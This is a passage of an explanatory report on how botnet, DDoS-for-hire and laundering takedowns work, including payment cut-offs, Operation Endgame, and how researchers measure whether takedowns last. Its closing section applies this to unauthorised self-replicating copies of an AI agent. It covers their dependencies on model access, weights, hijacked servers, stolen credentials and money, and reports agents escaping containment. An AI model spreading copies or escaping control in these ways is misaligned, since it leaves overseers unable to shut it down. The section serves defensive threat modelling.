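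All of this evidence is about shops. McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether botnets sent less spam as a result, and a spammer whose pharmacy closed could advertise something else.

### PayPal and the DDoS-for-hire services

A later campaign against websites that sell floods of junk traffic did measure the harm to victims. *Assessing the Aftermath* dates the campaign to 2017, the year the main study of its effects appeared, but PayPal began closing the sites' accounts in 2014.

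Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) describe the first round in *Stress Testing the Booters*. They monitored the payment pages of 23 services for about six weeks, then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them and any money in them. Thirteen of the services had shared at least one PayPal account with another of the 23, possibly because one person collected money for several. The average account lasted just over a week before the campaign and about three and a half days afterwards. The share of services able to take PayPal fell from 70–80 percent to 10–30 percent, and seven services closed.

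Most of the others added Bitcoin. They stayed in business but lost customers, many of whom did not know how to get Bitcoin. One service, Lizard Stresser, accepted only Bitcoin and turned fewer than 2 percent of its registered users into paying subscribers, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two services that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser was also notorious, so many people may have signed up out of curiosity, but 42 of its 225 support requests were from people who wanted to pay by PayPal.

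The best figures come from vDOS, a large service whose database leaked in 2016. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy (2017), in *Booted*, calculated that it had earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. In August 2015, vDOS had problems with its PayPal accounts. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), PayPal income that month was $12,458 below its average for the previous five months, a fall of 44 percent. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, or 71 percent, which replaced about half of the loss. Other card processors temporarily replaced the lost income, bringing in $18,167 in September, but they closed the accounts too once they learned what vDOS was selling. By July 2016, Bitcoin was the only remaining payment method, and monthly revenue had fallen from a peak of over $42,000 to about $20,000.

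An anonymous reader of KrebsOnSecurity objected that the owners were better off than these numbers suggest, because PayPal had been freezing so much of their money that $20,000 in Bitcoin was worth more to them than $40,000 mostly through PayPal. That could be true of the owners' profits, but it doesn't explain why attacks fell from just under 100,000 a month at the recorded peak to just under 60,000. Most customers who had relied on PayPal never came back. Without a comparison group, the PayPal closures can't be credited with the whole decline, but the timing and the customers' behaviour suggest they were a major cause.

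vDOS nevertheless stayed open for another year. It had very low costs, so it could lose half its revenue and remain profitable. It closed only in September 2016, when its two alleged owners were arrested in Israel.

### Exchanges and laundering services

PayPal is less of a threat to malware groups than it was to vDOS. A teenager who wants to knock an opponent out of a game may give up if paying is difficult, but a company whose files are encrypted has a strong reason to learn how to buy Bitcoin. Criminals who sell to one another also have more practice with such payments, and Karami and colleagues noted that payments between criminals are harder to disrupt than payments from ordinary consumers.

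Gangs can move Bitcoin between wallets without a bank's approval, but to spend the proceeds they usually need someone to exchange or disguise them, and several gangs may use the same service. One such service was Garantex, a Russian exchange. When the US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, it linked nearly $6 million of Garantex's transactions to Conti, the ransomware group that had paid Qakbot's operators. Garantex stayed open after the sanctions, but in March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its domains and servers and froze more than $26 million.

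A replacement exchange called Grinex was ready within weeks and took over Garantex's customers. The Treasury sanctioned Grinex as well in August 2025, saying Garantex's employees had created it to evade the earlier measures. The seizure took Garantex's machines and some of its money, but the staff remained and kept their relationship with the customers, which was enough to start again.

In a more recent operation, in June 2026, the FBI, Europol and other agencies seized the domain of AudiA6, a service that laundered ransomware payments, and also arrested suspects (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). Australian police said that money from an Australian ransomware victim had passed through the service (iTnews, *AudiA6 crypto launderers arrested, network taken down by police*). The arrests make it harder to repeat the Grinex manoeuvre, but AudiA6's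 customers can still take their next payment to a competitor. That is easier than finding a new bank, because no card network threatens the competitor with fines.

### Payment compared with servers

| | Command servers and hosting | Card payments | Cryptocurrency services |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated | Often a few upper servers behind many relays | Three banks behind 95% of spam advertising in 2010 | Several gangs may share one exchange or launderer |
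| Time to replace | Minutes for a domain, days for a host | Days to weeks, often with money forfeited | Weeks for Garantex; less for a customer who switches to an existing rival |
| Who must cooperate | Hosts, registries, internet providers, police | Card network and acquiring bank, usually after a brand owner complains | Exchanges, and police in the country where the service operates |
| Effect on existing bots | They lose contact | None directly | None directly |

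Card payments have their clearest advantage in cooperation. Visa can fine a bank in Baku or Riga without asking a court there, while police who want a server abroad need a foreign authority to act. Cryptocurrency lies somewhere in between, because large exchanges help investigators but exchanges set up to serve criminals have no interest in doing so. In November 2026, Binance and Coinbase took part in a Europol operation that traced more than $28.5 million behind illegal streaming services (Hunt, 2026, *Europol operation involving Binance, Coinbase and Chainalysis traces more than $28.5 million*).

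Bank accounts also take a long time to replace, which is a second advantage for reducing harm but matters less for stopping existing copies. Suppose Heron's operator needs three weeks to replace whatever defenders remove. If they remove servers A, B and C, the operator loses all 10,000 bots, as in the earlier example. If they close the bank account instead, the bots stay connected. After three weeks the operator has a new account and still has the botnet, except for any computers their owners have cleaned.

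A payment cut also affects operators unequally. Suppose Heron earns $40,000 a month and Plover earns $15,000, each costs $10,000 a month to run, and losing a shared bank halves both incomes. Heron still makes a profit of $10,000 a month, while Plover loses $2,500 and will probably close. Because removing the bank would probably end only one of the two families, the formulas for shared loss would overstate the result.

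Closing payment channels works best against people who have no other way to be paid, and even then the loss of income may not prevent them from rebuilding. Levchenko and colleagues put the price of 1,000 infected computers in Western countries at about $200, so replacing a botnet the size of Heron would have cost about $2,000. An operator with modest savings could afford that after months without revenue.

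## Acting against several families at once: Operation Endgame

If the malware families Heron and Plover have no server, host or bank in common, police can still stop both by carrying out two takedowns in the same week. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign whose first large action came in May 2024, works mainly this way. By November 2026 it had targeted 19 named families in five phases, some families more than once.

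### Why police began with loaders

Most of the early targets were loaders. Ransomware gangs can buy access from a loader's operator instead of breaking into companies themselves, so a few loaders can supply many gangs. Authorities linked the malware they targeted in 2024 to at least 15 ransomware groups, including Black Basta and Conti, according to The Record's *Over 100 malware servers shut down in 'largest ever' operation against botnets* (2024).

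When a loader is taken down, its customers can switch to another. They did so quickly after the Qakbot takedown of August 2023, according to Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024* (2024), which lists IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, DanaBot and Smoke Loader as the main alternatives. Ransomware customers can also switch, and rival services compete for them. When police took down the Hive service in January 2023, its rival BlackCat advertised its security to Hive's former customers. After police disrupted BlackCat's sites that December, LockBit tried to recruit BlackCat's customers.

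To see why timing matters, suppose four loaders each supply ransomware gangs with 1,000 newly infected computers a month. Each could supply 1,500 if there were enough demand, and each would need three months to rebuild after a takedown.

- If police remove one loader every three months for a year, the other three can always supply the full 4,000 a month, and the gangs lose nothing.
- If police remove all four in the same week, the gangs lose 4,000 computers a month for three months, or 12,000.
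- If police remove three and miss one, the survivor expands to 1,500 a month, and the loss over three months falls to 7,500.

Police carry out four takedowns in both of the first two cases. If the loaders had no spare capacity, the gangs would also lose 12,000 computers over the year when police removed the loaders one at a time, so the whole advantage of acting at once comes from the customers' ability to switch loaders. The example favors the police by assuming that gangs have no other way into a company, although Qakbot's group allegedly found one in spam bombing.

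The 2024 operation resembled the case with one survivor. It targeted four of the five alternatives that Europol listed, but not DanaBot, so the other loaders' customers still had at least one established supplier for another year.

### The five phases

The campaign grew out of the Emotet investigation, which continued after the 2021 takedown. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) reports that Emotet's operators had created the new botnets. The late May 2024 action combined seven investigations into various suspects and botnets, according to Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame botnets disrupted after international action*. A year later, the authorities targeted what Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) calls successor groups, along with other malware used to gain initial access to systems.

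In November 2025 the operation broadened its targets. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) describes action against the infostealer Rhadamanthys, which collects passwords and similar data; VenomRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer; and the botnet Elysium.

Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that the June 2026 phase disrupted SocGholish, StealC and Amadey. SocGholish spread through hacked websites that showed visitors a fake browser update. Police also cleaned 14,971 of these sites, which would have stayed hacked if police had only seized SocGholish's servers. But criminals may be able to get back in, because the login details for 1.4 million websites had leaked, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*.

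In November 2026 the coalition hit StealC again, along with a remote-control tool called CastleRAT and the loader Gootloader, which used hacked websites to offer fake legal documents. The operation secured 6.4 million victim datasets (Operation Endgame, *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*). Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and played a part in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

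| Phase | Families | Servers | Domains | Arrests or warrants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smoke Loader, Bumblebee, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests | €69 million traced to one suspect |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, TrickBot, WarmCookie | Over 300 | 650 | 20 international warrants | €3.5 million seized |
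| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest | None announced |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | None announced | €41 million flagged |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None | None |

In the money column, the €69 million is what one suspect had earned by renting out infrastructure for ransomware attacks. The authorities had permission to seize it in future actions but had not announced doing so. The headline on the coalition's June 2026 statement says that police seized the €41 million, but the text says only that they identified and flagged it, which restricts its use. Seizures over the whole campaign had reached €21.2 million by May 2025.

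Server counts are also a poor measure of success. The 1,025 servers of November 2025 are the largest number in the table, but a family that can rent new machines in a day may be harmed less by losing a thousand of them than another family is by losing its only signing key. The November 2026 total also seems to cover more than a week's work. It includes 102 StealC servers, and the Dutch police report *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026) appears to give a running total since June.

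Operation Endgame has led to fewer arrests than server takedowns. Its action weeks produced five arrests in all, and none were announced in the two phases of 2026. The November 2026 phase also brought no charges or cryptocurrency seizures (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*), though the Dutch police took investigative steps against Gootloader's main suspect.

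### Evidence that leads to the next case

Smoke Loader's operator, known as "Superstar", ran a pay-per-install service and kept a database of its customers. Police seized the database during Operation Endgame and matched usernames to real people. In April 2025 they detained five people, searched houses and questioned suspects. The customers had bought access to infected computers for ransomware, webcam spying, recording keystrokes and mining cryptocurrency. Some resold that access at a markup, and several suspects let police examine their devices, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

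The database therefore connected Smoke Loader to criminals who used quite different malware and may have run that malware from servers police had never found. A fallback channel does not protect against this, because an operator who rents a new server to replace a lost one still cannot take back a customer list that police have copied.

The same risk exists for ransomware services, whose servers can hold their customers' personal details and the keys for unlocking victims' files. Europol suggests this may be one reason some of the more capable customers have begun building their own ransomware from leaked code. If so, takedowns are leading part of the market to share less. Each later takedown would then reach fewer criminals, though those building their own ransomware would have less time for attacks.

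In the StealC case, evidence came from shared software. Each customer buys an installer and sets up a separate control panel, as Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) explains, so seizing any one panel would not have exposed everyone. But the panels ran the same code, and researchers found a flaw in it that let them collect data for the June 2026 takedown. At least one StealC customer had apparently found the flaw too and was using it to steal from other customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft and Allies Smash Shared Infrastructure of Amadey and StealC Malware*.

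After June the Dutch police watched continuously for new StealC servers. German investigators traced the rebuilt network to Virtualine, the bulletproof host whose website US authorities seized in October. Police found the targets for the next phase by continuing to investigate after the previous one, which is harder if they close the case when the servers go offline.

### The families that came back

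Several families recovered between phases:

- **Latrodectus** reappeared in June 2024, weeks after police had dismantled it, according to RussianPanda9xx, Fotopoulos and Salem, in *From a Single Click*. It was back on the target list in May 2025. The main announcements of the 2024 action do not name it, so its first takedown may have been a smaller part of the operation.
- **Bumblebee and TrickBot** were targets in both May 2024 and May 2025. For TrickBot it was at least the third takedown, counting the one in 2020.
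- **DanaBot** lost its command servers in May 2025, when US prosecutors also charged 16 people. About six months later the security company Zscaler found a new version with new command servers, as Paganini (2025), in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*, reports. The news came out on 12 November 2025, in the middle of Endgame's next action week, which had other targets.
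- **StealC** needed a second takedown within five months.

IcedID, Pikabot, SystemBC and Smoke Loader were not among the targets of later action weeks. Their absence is weak evidence that some of them have disappeared permanently, because police choose targets partly by what they can reach, and some operators may have moved to a new family.

DanaBot's return is the most informative case, because police hit it alongside six other families and prosecutors charged the people they believed were behind it. Taking down six competitors at the same time did not stop somebody with the source code from setting up new servers. A joint takedown can leave customers with fewer suppliers for a time, but each family still recovers at its own speed, and a loader that comes back early may even find more customers waiting.

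Uneven recovery also shortens the time that customers have no working loader to buy from. Suppose one of the four loaders in the example returns after a month and the others take three. The early one can supply 1,500 computers in each of the remaining two months, so the gangs' loss falls from 12,000 computers to 9,000. Police could prevent most of that drop by removing the early loader again as soon as it reappears, as the Dutch police tried to do with StealC. Large action weeks a year apart leave much more time for this kind of recovery.

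### Shared infrastructure or a shared date

Two families that stop on the same day may have shared a server, or police may have raided two unrelated servers that morning. The formulas for shared loss give the same answer in both cases if police are equally likely to succeed. But police can stop 20 families that share a host with one removal, instead of the 20 they would need if each family had its own host.

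If police could have stopped the second family by removing only the first family's infrastructure, the two families shared a dependency. Otherwise, they stopped together because police coordinated the takedowns.

Past takedowns give some evidence of whether malware families depend on shared servers. After police took down Qakbot alone, its customers moved to IcedID, Pikabot, DanaBot and Smoke Loader. Those four must have kept running, so none can have depended heavily on Qakbot's servers. In May 2024 police took down six other families, and DanaBot survived until US agents seized it a year later. This is weaker evidence, because DanaBot's operators could have lost some shared servers in 2024 and replaced them before anyone checked. The best time to check is the first few days after a takedown, before operators have rebuilt.

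Amadey and StealC are harder to classify. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that different criminals developed the two, but that AI-assisted analysis showed they relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft and its partners disrupted more than 200 command servers and cut off criminal control of over 18,000 infected computers. Amadey was also one of the loaders that delivered StealC, a connection separate from their shared infrastructure and similar to the one between Upatre and Dyre.

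Because the operation hit both families, it doesn't show what would have happened to StealC if only Amadey's servers had been taken down. StealC would probably have been partly disrupted, with customers whose panels were on the shared servers losing them and customers who had installed panels elsewhere continuing to collect passwords. Microsoft's account does not give the size of either group. The company also had a legal reason to stress the connection, since it used an American law against organised crime to treat both families as part of a single conspiracy. That is no reason to doubt that the two shared servers, but a conspiracy can exist in law without every StealC customer depending on Amadey's servers.

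Malware families can share people as well as servers. The families targeted in May 2024 seem to have had mostly separate infrastructure, but if Emotet's former operators were involved in several of them, arresting a few key people might have stopped more than one. Police arrested four suspects that week, yet Bumblebee and TrickBot were targets again a year later. Either the suspects were not essential to those two families, or others could take over their work.

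## Measuring whether a takedown lasts

Bumblebee and TrickBot returned after May 2024, but we can't tell from their return how much crime the takedown prevented in the meantime. To estimate that, researchers need a measure of criminal activity from well before the takedown to well after it, and a good idea of what would have happened without it.

### What can be measured

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
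|---|---|---|
| Contact with command servers | Whether the operator can still give orders | Bots may have moved to servers that nobody is watching |
| New infections | Whether the malware is still spreading | Operators may infect more computers to replace the bots they lost |
| Spam or attack volume | How much harm reaches victims | Other criminals may fill the gap, and demand varies with the season |
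| Criminal income | Whether the business still pays | Analysts see only the accounts and wallets they know about |
| Machines still infected | How much cleaning up remains | One machine can use many addresses, and many machines can share one |

These measures can give different results for the same takedown. In 2024, police in several countries seized the infrastructure of the ransomware service LockBit in Operation Cronos. LockBit was back within a week, according to *Assessing the Aftermath*. It remained active throughout the year, but *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites an estimate by the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80 percent. The operation would look like a failure if judged only by whether LockBit was online, but the revenue estimate suggests that it did serious damage.

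### Spam volume

Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, compared twelve takedowns using ten years of spam, from 2005 to 2014. The spam came from a trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. It had received 127 billion messages, which the researchers traced to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each provider and each week, they calculated

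wickedness = spam-sending addresses / customers

Worldwide, this figure never rose above 0.33 percent, but at one provider in Pakistan it increased more than 800-fold in a single week. With jumps like that, a simple before-and-after comparison can show an effect where there is none or hide a real one.

The researchers therefore built a model that predicted each provider's wickedness from its level the week before and from factors such as national income and the provider's position in the network. They then added a term for the week of each takedown and for each of the next six weeks. If those terms are b0 to b6, then

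change after six weeks = e^(b0 + b1 + ... + b6) − 1

For example, a term of −0.20 in the first week means an immediate fall of 18 percent. If a later week has a term of +0.15 and the rest are zero, the fall after six weeks is only 5 percent.

| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Connections cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Communications disrupted | Not significant | −3.5% |
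| Bredolab, October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, April 2011 | Communications disrupted | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Communications disrupted | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Communications disrupted | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Six of the twelve actions reduced wickedness in the first week. Five others showed no initial reduction, and all five were followed by higher levels after six weeks. Only Bredolab and Rustock reduced wickedness both immediately and after six weeks, and they were also the only two in which the authorities physically seized servers. The claim that the effects of seizures last longer is plausible, because an operator who loses the machines also loses the data on them, but it rests on these two cases, one of which included an arrest. The Bredolab estimate also overlaps with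 the closure of the spam business Spamit.com a few weeks earlier.

The model attributes to a takedown any change in spam during those weeks that its other terms can't explain, so the increase estimated for Virut could include a new campaign by an unrelated botnet. The data also come from a single spam trap, which Edwards and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted only a few unsophisticated gangs. For both reasons, the figure doesn't show that Virut's takedown doubled the world's spam. The limited sample may also be one reason why McColo's closure appears to have had a much smaller effect here than in other measurements of spam.

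Edwards and colleagues found that takedowns had no significant effects beyond six weeks. Spam did decline over the longer term, in two stages that began in December 2010 and June 2012, but they think better filters and pressure on card payments probably contributed more.

### New infections

Spam is a late sign of infection, and some malware never sends any. Ife and colleagues instead examined the files that 12 million users of Symantec's security products downloaded, sampling one day a week for a year from October 2015. They followed three malware families, Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, across 81.5 million downloads.

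A sinkhole operation targeted Dridex, a banking trojan, from October to December 2015. The number of servers distributing it grew throughout the operation and peaked around the end of February. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been retaliating, since police had arrested one of them in August. Dridex's use of servers in the United States and Britain, the countries leading the operation, also increased.

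However, the sinkhole targeted command servers, while the study counted servers that delivered the malware, which may have been different machines. An operator who is losing old bots also has good reason to infect new computers, so more downloads could even mean the sinkhole was working. Dridex's activity declined for months starting in March, and the researchers could not determine why. An evaluation that ended in February would have given a very different impression from one that ended in September.

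Dorkbot's network activity dropped briefly after police and security companies seized servers and set up a sinkhole in December. But the activity had already been erratic, and the number of web addresses distributing the malware peaked about every 12 weeks, so the takedown may not have caused the drop.

Upatre is the hardest case to explain. Its downloads fell sharply in the weeks after Russian police arrested the operators of Dyre in November 2015. But Upatre was the loader that installed Dyre, so losing Dyre should not have stopped Upatre from spreading. The two may have shared servers or staff, in which case police had removed a shared dependency without knowing it. Or Upatre may have lost its most important customer, in which case another customer could have revived it. Download records can't show which explanation is right. By the following April, Upatre had switched to generated domain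 names and a file-hosting site.

### Attack volume

Researchers have studied the DDoS-for-hire market in more detail, partly because many of the sites publish their own attack counts. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 such sites. These services often use reflection, sending a small request to somebody else's server with the victim's address forged as the sender. The server, called a reflector, then sends a much larger reply to the victim.

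Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, bought attacks on their own network to learn what this traffic looked like. They then compared traffic at a major internet exchange and an internet provider before and after the seizures. At the exchange, requests to one common type of reflector fell to about 23 percent of their previous level over 30 days. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of victims fell significantly.

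The drop in requests therefore makes the seizures look highly effective, but the victim counts show no benefit. Kopp and colleagues point out that the reflectors remained online for other attackers to use. This doesn't fully explain how far fewer requests could produce about as much attack traffic, but some of the missing requests may have been searches for usable reflectors rather than attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* cites the study as evidence that attacks fell for a few weeks, but the study found that drop only in requests, not in the traffic that reached victims.

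The next large action came in two waves. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 sites, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five sites returned, in a median of 19 hours, and 23 never did. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized the domains of 11 sites, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours. But the domains that replaced those seized in the first wave attracted 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the old ones.

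*Assessing the Aftermath* used four sources of data on attacks. Two were networks of decoy servers that pose as reflectors and record attempts to use them. The others were alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT and the sites' own attack counts. A regression model separated the effect of the first wave from trends and seasonal changes. It also estimated the effect of Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The percentages below are converted from the model's coefficients, and the NETSCOUT figures cover only the type of attack that these sites commonly sell.

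| Source | Attacks a week, before and after the first wave | Estimated effect of the first wave | Estimated effect of Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT alerts | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Sites' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9%, not significant |

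The study estimates that the overall fall was 20 to 40 percent and lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources.

Even the first result is uncertain, because attacks in the Hopscotch and NETSCOUT data fell about as much during the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures. AmpPot provides the best evidence for a real effect, since attacks there had risen slightly the year before. *Assessing the Aftermath* concludes that the takedown probably contributed to the fall but treats the measured drop as an upper bound. That seems right, and the true effect may have been well below 20 percent. The data cover only two Christmases, which is little basis for judging how attacks normally change at that time of year.

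### Machines still infected

Conficker shows what happens to infected computers after a botnet's operators lose control and give up. The working group that registered the worm's domain names had cut off most of the botnet by early 2009, but the worm could still spread between computers without commands from its operators. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracks the infection in 62 countries, using records from the group's sinkhole up to September 2014.

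The number of infected machines kept growing after the operators lost control, and in most countries peaked around the end of 2010. After that, it fell by a median of 0.9 percent a week, which gives an annual decline of

1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = 37 percent

At that rate the number of infections takes about a year and a half to halve and almost ten years to fall to 1 percent of its peak. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

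Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help notify owners and clean their computers. Infections did not decline detectably faster in those countries than elsewhere, but there were so few of them that the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer posed a direct threat, but a computer that still has it is probably open to other malware too. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. The overlap was 6 percent when the researchers compared the lists day by day.

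Changing internet addresses distort such counts more in some countries than in others. A German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. If each country had 1,000 infected computers that were always on, a weekly count could show 7,000 addresses in Germany and 1,000 in the Netherlands. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses by the hour. This misses computers that are switched off but makes countries easier to compare. They also removed sudden drops that occurred when the sinkhole was offline, because these would have looked like successful clean-ups.

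A more recent case suggests that cleanup is still slow. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) tracked Crackonosh, malware that uses victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, after the antivirus company Avast identified it. The number of addresses seen each day fell from about 90,000 in October 2022 to 40,000 in January 2024 and 26,000 in February 2025. It fell by an average of about 41 percent a year, close to Conficker's rate.

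Cleaning a computer infected with password-stealing malware doesn't end the harm, because criminals can still use what they have already taken. A count of active infections doesn't measure this remaining risk. After the StealC takedown in June 2026, Shadowserver sent out a list of past infections so that victims could change their stolen credentials. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* describes a similar report on Rhadamanthys in November 2025.

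### Where the crime goes

DDoS attacks recovered within about six weeks of the first wave in 2022, although the seized sites never regained most of their visitors. Many of the sites' customers had probably gone elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, which means changing targets, places or methods to get around an obstacle. Ife and colleagues distinguish it from adaptation, in which offenders as a group find new opportunities over a longer period, and from defiance, in which offenders commit more crime in retaliation, as Dridex's operators may have done.

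Displacement can take different forms in the same market. After the 2018 seizures, large surviving DDoS-for-hire sites took over customers from those that had closed. After the first wave of seizures in 2022, the two largest sites, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, stayed about the same size, and the recovery came from new, smaller sites. Police could have reversed much of the 2018 recovery by seizing a few large sites, but that would not have worked against the many small ones that appeared later.

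There are signs of displacement after Operation Endgame too. Khushal's *Analyzing the Impact of the Operation Endgame Takedown on Rhadamanthys* reports that the November 2025 action left very little Rhadamanthys activity, but that most of the malware's users seemed to be moving to competitors such as Vidar. The source is a forum post without published figures, so the evidence is weak, but it fits what happened after the Qakbot takedown.

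Criminals who lose a host also appear to have many alternatives. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examined advertisements for criminal infrastructure on Telegram. The most active seller posted only 3.43 percent of them, and 79 percent of active sellers offered more than one kind of service. But counting advertisements can't show how many sellers rent from the same data centre, just as counting proxy brands didn't show how many relied on NetNut.

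Spam may have moved between countries as well. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, Edwards and colleagues found that wickedness had fallen in South America but risen in the rest of the world. After the Bredolab takedown, wickedness nearly doubled in the Czech Republic while falling worldwide. They suggest that botnets may look for new victims elsewhere after a takedown, though their data can't distinguish this from unrelated changes in each region.

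### What would have happened anyway

All these studies have trouble establishing cause, because police don't choose their targets at random. They tend to act against families that are large or causing unusual harm, and such families may be about to decline anyway. Suppose Heron sends an average of 10 million spam messages a day, but the number varies a lot from month to month. Police act after a month in which it averaged 16 million. If the next month is average, Heron's spam falls by 38 percent even if the takedown achieved nothing.

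A comparison can also understate a takedown's effect. Several DDoS-for-hire sites closed a few weeks before the first wave of seizures. If they closed because they expected police action, a comparison that starts on the day of the seizures doesn't count those closures as part of the effect.

Comparing the target with a similar family that police left alone helps with some of these problems, but displacement can spoil the comparison. Say Heron and Plover each send 100 million messages a day. After a takedown, Heron falls to 40 million, and some of its customers move to Plover, which rises to 130 million. Heron is down by 60 million and Plover is up by 30 million, so the estimated effect is a drop of 90 million messages a day, even though total spam has fallen by only 30 million.

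The best comparison in this field comes from Britain's National Crime Agency, which paid for search advertisements from December 2017 to June 2018 warning people in the UK that DDoS attacks were illegal. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. A worldwide change in the market would probably have affected those countries too, so the advertisements are a likely cause. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Seizing a website affects customers everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected country to use for comparison.

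### Judging an official claim of success

Official announcements usually come too early to include evidence of lasting effects. Eurojust announced the June 2026 phase of Operation Endgame five days after the action week ended. The November 2025 announcement gave the number of servers and domains taken, and Eurojust also reported finding login data for more than 100,000 cryptocurrency wallets that thieves had not yet emptied. The wallet finding is better evidence of prevented harm than a server count, if the owners find out in time to move their money.

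Some questions to ask about any such claim:

1. Does it measure harm, or only police work? Seized servers are police work. Fewer attacks, lower criminal income and bots that can no longer receive orders are results.
2. Does the measure match the target? Downloads of Dridex could rise even if a sinkhole had cut off its existing bots.
3. How much time has passed? Six weeks is a reasonable minimum for spam and attacks, but Emotet took almost ten months to return and Qakbot about three, so both would have passed a six-week test.
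4. What is the comparison? A single bad month makes a poor baseline, and a December takedown needs comparing with earlier Decembers.
5. Did crime fall across the whole market, or only for the family that police targeted?
6. Do independent sources agree, especially ones that measure different things?
7. What do the criminals still have? If the operators are free and have their code, money and customers, they can rebuild, and infected machines or stolen passwords may still be useful to someone else.

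## Finding what copies of an AI agent would depend on

Police who take down a botnet often leave its operator free to rebuild with whatever code and money remain. If an AI agent were running without permission, its copies might do the rebuilding themselves, by renting or breaking into new machines. Anyone trying to stop them would need to know what the copies got from the original agent and who could take it away.

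As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining population of AI copies outside tests. Such a population would have to make new copies at least as fast as defenders removed old ones. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of incident. Its running example is an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face in spring and summer 2026. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to contain them. Full escape is still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Infiltration of an organisation from inside is also hypothetical.

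A large, unnoticed population of copies is also unlikely for now. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that current models need so much storage and computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. A list of what copies would depend on therefore has to be based on how agents work and on laboratory experiments.

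### What a copy might inherit

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and use other programs. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A copy of an agent can either send requests to a company that runs the model on its own servers, or have the weights and run the model itself.

| What copies may inherit | Who can revoke it | How fast, once someone decides to | Which copies it affects |
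|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a company's model | The company, or a government that orders it to act | Seconds to hours | All that use the account, or all that use the model |
| Model weights | Nobody, once they are on an outside machine | Not possible | None, until someone shuts down the machine |
| Rented servers | The cloud company | Minutes to days | All on the same customer account |
| Hijacked servers | Each machine's owner or internet provider | Days to months | Usually those on one machine |
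| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | The service that issued them | Minutes, though open sessions may last longer | All that log in with them |
| Money | Banks, card processors, exchanges | Days to weeks | All whose bills it pays |
| Stored memory and instructions | Whoever runs the storage | Hours to days | All that read from it, though they may keep running |

Most of these speeds are rough estimates, since nobody has had to do this to a population of AI copies. They also leave out the time it takes to find the copies, which could be much longer.

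In an invented example that combines the entries, 100 copies of an agent called Wren are running without permission, and they all call one company's model through the same stolen account. Sixty are on servers rented from one cloud company, and each of the other 40 is on a hijacked machine with a different owner. Closing the stolen account would stop all 100 copies, cancelling the cloud contract would stop 60, and cleaning one hijacked machine would stop one.

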